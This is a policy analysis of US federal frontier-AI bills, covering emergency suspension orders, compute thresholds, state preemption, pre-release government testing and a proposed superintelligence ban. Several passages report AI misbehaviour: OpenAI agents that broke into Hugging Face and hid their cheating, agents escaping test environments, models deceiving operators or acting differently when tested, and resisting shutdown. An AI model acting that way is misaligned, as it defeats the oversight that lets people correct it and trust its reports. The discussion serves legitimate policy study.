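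The order would have to state the basis for acting, the restrictions, the timetable for complying and the conditions for lifting it. If a repair could remove the danger, the order would have to describe the repair. The Secretary could also issue a narrow order that suspends only the model's answers about biology and leaves it available for programming, or one that lets verified hospitals keep using it. Hospitals and other customers would lose less than in a complete shutdown.

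At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate, and the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. But if the government took more than 45 days to rule, the provisional order would expire, and the Secretary could not issue another one on the same facts.

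A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, it would also have to apply them and include the results. The Secretary could renew the order for 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding about the current danger. If the developer fixed the jailbreak in May, it could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

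Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, which in this case would be 43 days after the model went off the market. The developer could then sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and appeal that court's decision. The court would have to move quickly, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the developer would not win merely by showing that the Secretary had probably misjudged the risk.

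The June export restrictions on Fable 5 ended in less than three weeks. A provisional order that short could end without an ordinary court challenge, even if it was a mistake. Unlike Anthropic, the company would receive written reasons and a hearing date, but it could not recover its lost sales.

Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation for each day the violation lasted. A developer that earned more than $3.65 billion a year from the model would still take in more each day than one violation cost. Its managers would probably worry more about prison, because anyone who willfully broke an order or directed someone else to do so could face up to ten years.

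The order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model the developer trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to get around it, but not an outsider running a downloaded copy independently.

### How imminent is imminent?

The bill's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines more loosely than the name suggests, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so a model might meet the definition because that risk is present today, even if the harm is years away.

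On that reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any model that failed a serious assessment. That would give the verifiers' reports force that the auditing section doesn't give them, but it would also turn an emergency power into an ordinary one. A court might well require some urgency, because the section's title and short deadlines suggest it. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

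The definition also affects a protection the bill would give developers. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. The clause seems meant to prevent improvised measures like the June order.

Officials could still get around the clause in two ways. They might give another reason for acting, such as keeping a model from a foreign military, and the developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. They could also use export controls or some other improvised power against a model trained with less computing, because the clause protects only frontier models.

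### Models trained below the threshold

Many of the strongest models may fall outside the bill for that reason. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.

Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But most of the bill's duties apply to particular models, so that status would not extend those duties to its smaller models.

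| Duty | Would it apply to a covered developer's model below 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|
| Public report at release | No |
| Safety framework and the yearly audit of it | No, because the framework need only apply to frontier models |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | No, even if the developer lost control of the model |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Not for the model itself, though the verifier would examine the company's general practices |
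| Emergency orders | No, unless the model derived from one named in an order |
| Registration | The company would register anyway because of its larger models |

A covered developer could release two models that are equally good at designing a pathogen, one trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the other, thanks to a better method, with 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The bill would require a risk report for the first model and let the Secretary suspend it, but would impose no requirements for the second. A developer whose models had all stayed below the compute threshold would have no duties under the bill.

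The bill's rule for counting computing helps a little. It adds the computing used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications to that used for the original training, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. But if a developer trains a separate, smaller model on a large model's answers, the smaller model's total probably would not include the computing used to train the large one.

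Outsiders would also struggle to tell which models the bill covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high, and the report developers would publish at release would not have to include the true figure.

The Under Secretary could not correct the problem, because the bill allows the threshold to be raised but not lowered. Every two years, officials would review whether to raise the computing and money thresholds. They would have to choose the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk and to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold because they let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If officials concluded that 10<sup>25</sup> was now the right level, they could publish that conclusion but could not lower the threshold to match.

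One argument for this restriction is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover universities and start-ups that pose little danger. Legislators may also worry that an agency would expand its own reach. But the money tests already spare small companies the heaviest duties, so Congress could lower the computing threshold, or let the Under Secretary do so, without making a university hire a verifier. It could instead copy the EU, where the Commission can designate a capable model that used less computing than the EU's threshold.

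The state laws use the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so they have the same problem. But a state legislature could fix its own law next year, if federal law still allowed it to.

### Preemption in the draft and in the bill

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. Bullock thought the draft's federal rules were good, but that this clause made it harmful overall. He expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect, not only its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a power federal law reserved to the federal government. A state law on AI products might be overturned for the same reason if a company could comply only by changing how it trained a model.

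He thought the draft would almost certainly displace some laws, including a Texas statute that prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to produce CSAM. The sponsors' frontier safety bill could thus have removed one of the few proactive rules on CSAM, a harm that frontier bills leave out. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

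The introduced bill is much narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments of that work, and reporting incidents. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office says the clause targets the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but endorsed the revised version, according to Capitol Releases.

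The bill as introduced goes further than the draft in one respect. Its preemption is narrower but has no end date, so it would last until Congress changed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel at which the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year limit on state action, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That limit was in the draft, not the bill.

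The wording also leaves a gap below the computing threshold. The ban on state incident-reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model", while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. If a developer lost control of a model trained with 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, federal law would not require a report and states could not require one. The gap may be smaller for disclosure and audits, because the bill ties those areas to catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of frontier models. Limiting the whole clause to models that the federal duties cover would close the gap.

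States would keep more power over dangerous models than the sponsors may have intended. A state law that banned releasing an unreasonably risky model, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, might survive because it is neither a disclosure rule nor a reporting rule, as long as the state did not demand certification or an outside assessment. Courts would also have to decide what "new" means. The sponsors plainly want to displace existing state laws, but a state could argue that obligations it enacted before the federal statute are not new.

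### Trahan's rewrite and the bill's prospects

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a different version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that this version would change the clause to "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had still not been released on November 29.

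*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico story about other changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

A federal floor would let states keep experimenting, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured somebody. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but it would cover fewer incidents. A court would probably uphold the law if it compared only the deadlines, but might not if it compared the two reporting systems as a whole.

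Technology companies wanted preemption to give them one set of rules, and they would lose much of that. At the December panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the real question was whether the country would have a harmonized approach. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. Displacing three similar frontier laws that apply to a few very large companies would presumably save far less. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

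The bill has made little formal progress. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of early December, the House had not voted on the bill, and it will lapse in early January with this Congress's other unfinished bills.

Trahan would then need to reintroduce it in a Congress that her party controls. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at no fewer than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster, and of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. She would still need some Republicans, who may find a version with a floor harder to support. In February, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's state senate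 that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's own frontier transparency bill. That letter is weak evidence of how President Trump would treat a federal law, because his administration has mainly objected to states regulating AI separately. But a floor would let states continue to do so.

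## Bills that would require government testing or approval before release

The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers examine the largest developers' models and would let the Commerce Department suspend a model only in an emergency. Three other proposals in Congress would have a federal agency examine the strongest models before public release, but only the strictest of the three would let the agency block a release.

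The idea has had support in both parties. In late 2024, five senators, including Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, proposed a Commerce Department office to review frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment, according to Sen. Maggie Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

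### Warner's 21-day rule

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the mildest of the three bills, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), on July 21, 2026. It would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market.

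The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition could cover the efficient models that fall below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. It also covers more dangers than the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, where coverage depends only on a model's cyber ability.

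A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop the tests used to determine which models qualify. Its members would come from several agencies and from outside government, including people who work for AI developers. NIST would have to open a public registry of frontier models within 90 days of enactment, but the Board would not have to meet until day 120. Developers might therefore have to register before it was clear which models belonged in the registry.

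A bad test result would not block release. The NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and the developer could ignore it. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, adds that the bill has no rule for tests that take longer than 21 days and no process for settling disputes about the results.

Suppose the NSA found in the second week that a model could take over a power company's control systems. The agency could warn the developer, and power companies could use an NSA test environment to see how the model affected their own systems, which they would have about a week to strengthen. After 21 days the developer could release the model unchanged, unless officials used another power to stop it, as they did in June with export controls.

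A developer that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. That is at least $36.5 million a year, more than the $30 million the firm in the earlier example gains by skipping its precaution. But the fine is for withholding the model, so the firm could hand its model over on time, learn that it needed the precaution, and still skip it without incurring this fine.

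Before bringing a case, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and grant the NSA access. A developer that released a model early could apparently escape the fine by doing both. This might be tolerable for a model that runs only on the company's servers, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Congress should probably deny the seven days to anyone who publishes weights before giving the NSA access.

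In support of the bill, Warner argues that the worst national security failures often come when the government recognizes a threat but waits for a crisis (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*). S. 5061 had no cosponsors as of August, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. In October Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with two fellow Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* places it among efforts to strengthen federal oversight.

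Warner put CSAM in a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), it would create a NIST-led process for testing models and stop federal agencies from buying systems that can generate CSAM. The purchasing ban would not stop developers from selling those systems to other buyers. The bill would also let people sue over AI-generated CSAM that uses their likeness.

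### The Energy Department's testing program

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further with S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create a testing program in the Energy Department. The department's nuclear security agency has tested Claude models for dangerous knowledge. Developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in the program, and nobody could deploy such a system without doing so. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, ten times the fine Warner proposed.

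On request, a developer would have to hand over whatever the department needed to run the program. That could include:

- the system's code and weights;
- the data used to train it;
- the software that runs it;
- details of its design and training.

A developer would have to take part once it took steps to start training a covered system for use in commerce, so the department could examine a future product before its release. It is less clear whether the department could demand a research prototype that the developer never meant to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

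The tests would estimate how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, deception of the system's operators, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary and threats to critical infrastructure. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market, which is much harder to measure in a laboratory. The department's testers would have to match the skill of sophisticated attackers, and the developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

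This bill does not set a standard that systems must meet before release either. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a system that received a terrible report. Because the bill does not define participation, the department might argue that a company that released a system halfway through testing had not participated. That argument could delay a release, but it would not give the department a lasting power to refuse one.

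The sponsors seem to have wanted to gather evidence before setting stricter rules. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including any standards or licensing requirements that the test results supported. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

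Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to become an active one. It also noted that the bill has no new funding. That is a serious weakness, because the department would have less than a year to set up classified tests, run them and learn from the results.

The computing threshold has the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's, but the Energy Secretary could propose a lower threshold or a different definition. Either change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

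In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter reported by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election. The bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

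Some supporters of federal testing now want more than S. 2938 offers. When Hawley introduced the bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised it in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. A year later, ARI joined a coalition letter to Senate leaders calling for binding safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). Neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 would set a standard that a model had to meet.

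### The ban on superintelligence and the pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

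Individuals who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The pause would last until the department wrote its rules. Any delay would keep developers from building their next models, so the companies would want the department running quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a reluctant administration could let developers avoid having a verifier by delaying the rules. A president who opposed this bill's pause could end it early by approving weak rules. President Trump might well do so, since he told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

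The sponsors argue that the bill would hold companies to their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements of the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

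### What would count as superintelligence

The definition has already changed once. The version in Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. The version described in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

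The newer wording is narrower, but officials would still have to decide which humans to compare a model with. A model might outperform most adults in nearly every subject and still fall short of the best specialist in each.

Officials would also have to count domains. If they listed 20 and a model beat human experts in 11, a majority, the law would ban the model. If they then split one of the other nine, such as legal work, into three specialties in which the model also fell short, it would lead in 11 of 22, exactly half, and this part of the definition would no longer ban it.

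The other part is even harder to test, because nobody can run a trial to see whether a model could destroy humanity. The bill therefore also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these characteristics as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

Officials could test for these abilities, but some existing models may already have them. Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating.

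According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could keep a model if it removed them. The department would have to decide whether using classifiers to block dangerous conversations, as Anthropic does, counts as removal.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running despite a shutdown attempt among the criteria for superintelligence. The sponsors' summaries treat dangerous capabilities separately from superintelligence. This difference could determine whether a developer had to repair a model or destroy it.

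S. 2938 has its own definition of superintelligence, which requires long periods of autonomous work, human-level performance in most domains and the potential to modify itself in ways that escape control. A mistake in this definition would matter less than one in the Sanders-Casar bill, because the Energy Department would use the term only to guide research and advice. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, an engineer could go to prison depending on what the term covers, and courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. That bill's requirement to submit plans before development might help, since engineers could learn the department's view before they started.

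### How this compares with approving a new drug

Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". New drugs are probably the best example for his argument. An American company cannot sell one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must first show that the drug is safe and effective, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear.

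| System | Who must prove safety before release? | What if the agency is late? | What if the results are bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5061 | Nobody | The developer can release after 21 days | The developer gets voluntary guidance |
| S. 2938 | Nobody, though the developer must cooperate | The bill sets no deadline for testing and does not clearly make release wait | The developer gets a report |
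| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Presumably the developer, which needs approval | The model stays off the market | The department can refuse approval |
| New drugs | The company | The drug stays off the market | The FDA can refuse approval |

Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA acted. Around 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking its maker for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA now aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months, but the company still has to wait if the review takes longer.

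Warner's 21-day period is weaker than the 1938 rule, which let the FDA stop a drug if it objected in time. The Sanders-Casar bill is closer to the 1962 rule, but under it an understaffed department could keep a safe and useful model from the public for months.

The FDA and the company can also agree in advance on a trial's endpoints, the results that will decide whether the drug worked. For a cancer drug, an endpoint might be the number of patients alive after five years. Once they formally agree on a trial's design, the FDA can generally depart from it only if an important new scientific issue arises, and the company can't search the data afterward for a more flattering result.

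The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows why agreeing on an endpoint in advance would matter for AI. Its main measure showed no benefit from the models, but results on the intermediate steps suggested some. Without an agreed endpoint, a developer seeking approval would emphasize the main measure, while a worried official would point to the intermediate steps. S. 5061's Board would decide which test results make a model a frontier model, but the bill does not require it to decide which results would make one safe enough to release.

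Even with good endpoints, an AI regulator would learn less from testing than the FDA does. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. No equivalent trial exists for an engineered pandemic, so AI regulators would have to rely on substitutes, such as a model's score on virology questions. The FDA also uses substitutes, such as accepting lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug will prevent strokes, but decades of evidence connect the two. Nobody has comparable evidence connecting virology scores to attacks. A model, unlike a drug, might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

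### Delay, stolen weights and the advantage to large firms

A review as slow as the FDA's would hardly work for models that developers replace every few weeks. Warner's three-week period would be much easier to manage. King & Spalding suggests that developers start building a period of federal access into their release plans. The NSA could test a model while the company finishes its own checks.

Even a short wait could do harm if it delayed a safety fix. S. 5061 does not specify whether a modified model needs a new 21-day period, so a developer that retrained a model to block a dangerous jailbreak might have to leave the old version running for three more weeks. An exemption for urgent safety fixes would solve this.

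Sanders does not deny that his bill would cause delay. He compares AI companies to drivers racing toward a cliff and says they need to brake, not just ease off the gas. Casar says the pause would not cover all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Their answer on foreign competition is less complete. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek an agreement, but the American pause would not depend on reaching one. If China refused to agree, its developers could keep working while American developers waited.

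Another objection is that government copies of model weights would attract thieves. S. 5061 would give the NSA access to the weights of every covered model, and S. 2938 would let the Energy Department request them. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts traced to the NSA, and one of them was used in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A stolen frontier model could be more useful to an attacker than any single hacking tool.

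Both bills include some protection. S. 2938 provides for classified testing, and S. 5061 provides for a secure test environment with limits on what researchers may publish. Warner's office says his bill would also strengthen defenses against foreign theft. PRIA describes one such measure, a pilot program in which the NSA would give companies classified warnings about threats to the AI supply chain.

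These measures might make the companies' own copies safer, but an additional copy would still carry risk. Officials need deep access for some tests, because a model's public version may refuse questions that a modified version would answer. They could often get that access on the developer's premises, as Illinois auditors will with sensitive documents. Congress could require on-site testing unless the agency explained why it needed its own copy.

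Federal review could favor large firms, which can more easily afford the lawyers, secure facilities and staff it requires. Neither S. 5061 nor S. 2938 exempts developers with little revenue. Warner's bill has no computing threshold, so its definition might also cover a small company or a university that altered an open model and offered it to the public.

The bills address this objection to different degrees. Few small firms can afford to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so S. 2938 would rarely affect them unless they substantially modified one that someone else had trained. S. 5061 would subsidize access to the NSA's test environment for companies and independent experts but would not cover their legal fees.

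Sanders says his bill would keep "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules. Yet a pause on development could protect those companies from competition. If they could keep selling their existing models, a challenger would have to wait for the new department before training a better one.

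## The Senate negotiations and the companies' drafts: a duty of care and a judge's order

In September 2026, the most likely route to a federal law was a draft that three senators were negotiating in private. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Sources described it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The senators had not published their text, but AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending comments on it to congressional staff. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published its own proposal.

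### What the three senators discussed

The draft would have put a "duty of care" on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products.

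The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The company could challenge that decision in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. States would have lost the ability to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

Courts usually apply a duty of care after an accident, when they decide whether the defendant was careful enough. With the power to demand proof, the Secretary could have checked a developer's care before an accident. The duty could also have gone further than Warner's S. 5061 or Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, which let a developer ignore a bad test result. If carelessness itself broke the law, a developer that ignored a serious warning would have had to explain why that was reasonable.

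### Why "reasonable" needs a standard

Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. Under a traditional test in American courts, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. The firm in the earlier example would therefore have to take its $50 million precaution if the yearly chance of the $10 billion disaster were above 0.5%. Because nobody can measure that chance, the Secretary might put it at 1% and call the firm careless, while the firm puts it at 0.3% and calls itself reasonable. The firm could send the Secretary an honest analysis concluding that it was careful, and the Secretary would have nothing to check it against.

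Courts also look at what other companies do, but that helps less when there are only a handful of frontier developers, because if all of them skip a precaution, skipping it is normal practice. Hand also dealt with this problem, in a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners had fitted radios that could receive weather reports, but he held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious safeguard. Judges can use that principle to find fault after an accident, but engineers can't use it to determine in advance which safeguards to build.

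A written standard could replace the argument over probabilities with a rule that is easier to check, such as requiring a developer to block certain answers once a model does well enough on a particular test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August by the advocacy group ARI, takes this approach. Each developer would specify in its safety framework which test results or model behavior trigger action, and a federal regulator would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. The regulator could raise the minimum when one company showed that a stronger safeguard worked, even if its competitors had not adopted it. That would make it harder for the industry to define reasonable care through its usual practices.

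### How the talks stalled

Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators soon disagreed about how far the bill should go. They also had little time, because the House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 elections and the Senate for three.

On September 14 President Trump said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a bill. The government does have tools, such as the export-control letter it sent Anthropic in June, but that letter rested on a disputed reading of the law, and prosecution normally comes after the harm. No existing federal power requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

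Thune was more hopeful about Trump, whom he described as "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026).

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary Accord the same day.

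The senators apparently came close to a deal again in October. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. If the report is right, one developer had enough influence to delay a bill that would regulate it.

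### Cantwell's October framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had also commented on the draft. The framework she published on October 7 fills the gap in the duty of care by having NIST write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test these systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk.

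Developers would have to give testers the access they need, disclose serious risks and report certain incidents, including failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over an agent. Cantwell's list of dangers includes agents that escape secure testing environments, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

Cantwell wants government scientists to lead the testing. At a committee hearing she named the national laboratories and federal experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Her framework also proposes a direct line to China, like the Cold War "red phone", for use when an AI incident threatens either country.

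These are principles rather than a bill, and they don't specify who could stop a model that failed its audit. They have mattered more since the election because Cantwell could chair the committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

### Anthropic's draft bill

CNA, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

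Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk from one of the three causes would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency or officer could suspend it.

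The short list of causes leaves a serious gap. Suppose a jailbreak made a model give detailed help with spreading nerve gas. Commerce could not ask for a suspension under the draft, because the weapon is chemical, and the draft would bar every other agency from ordering a suspension. Anthropic's own safety framework covers chemical and biological weapons together, so it is hard to see why the company's bill should separate them.

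Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who criticized the House draft's preemption clause, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems right for emergencies, since the House bill covers more kinds of weapons and lets the Secretary act without waiting for a judge. It also requires verifiers to be licensed, while Anthropic's evaluators would only have to register.

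Anthropic's draft may do better on which models it covers. If it keeps the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations from the company's June framework, it would cover many strong models that the FRONTIER Act misses, including some of Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's June framework also proposes strong disclosure rules. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. To limit shopping for lenient evaluators, an agency would rate evaluators and could assign the best ones to developers at random. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their own evaluators.

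The draft would override some state laws, including California's. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only if the federal system met or exceeded the strongest measures in the company's framework. Those measures included possible fines for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, even when no disaster was imminent. A law that allowed suspension only in an emergency, and did not penalize weak safeguards before then, would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

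### A judge's order or a secretary's order

The table compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act and with ARI's August blueprint, which combines the two approaches.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, per CNA | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suspends the model? | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Designated senior officials |
| When does the order take effect? | Immediately | When the judge issues it | Immediately |
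| What must the government show? | "Adequate evidence", at a hearing after the provisional order | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| When does a court get involved? | Usually after a final order, up to 45 days later | Before the suspension | The government must go to court within 72 hours |

A secretary can act faster than a judge, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, in urgent cases without first hearing from the other side. The government would still need time to write down its evidence, and a judge new to the subject would need time to understand it. If a jailbreak that helps people spread a pathogen is already online, even one day could matter. In June, though, officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause its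 models, and government lawyers could have prepared a court filing while they did.

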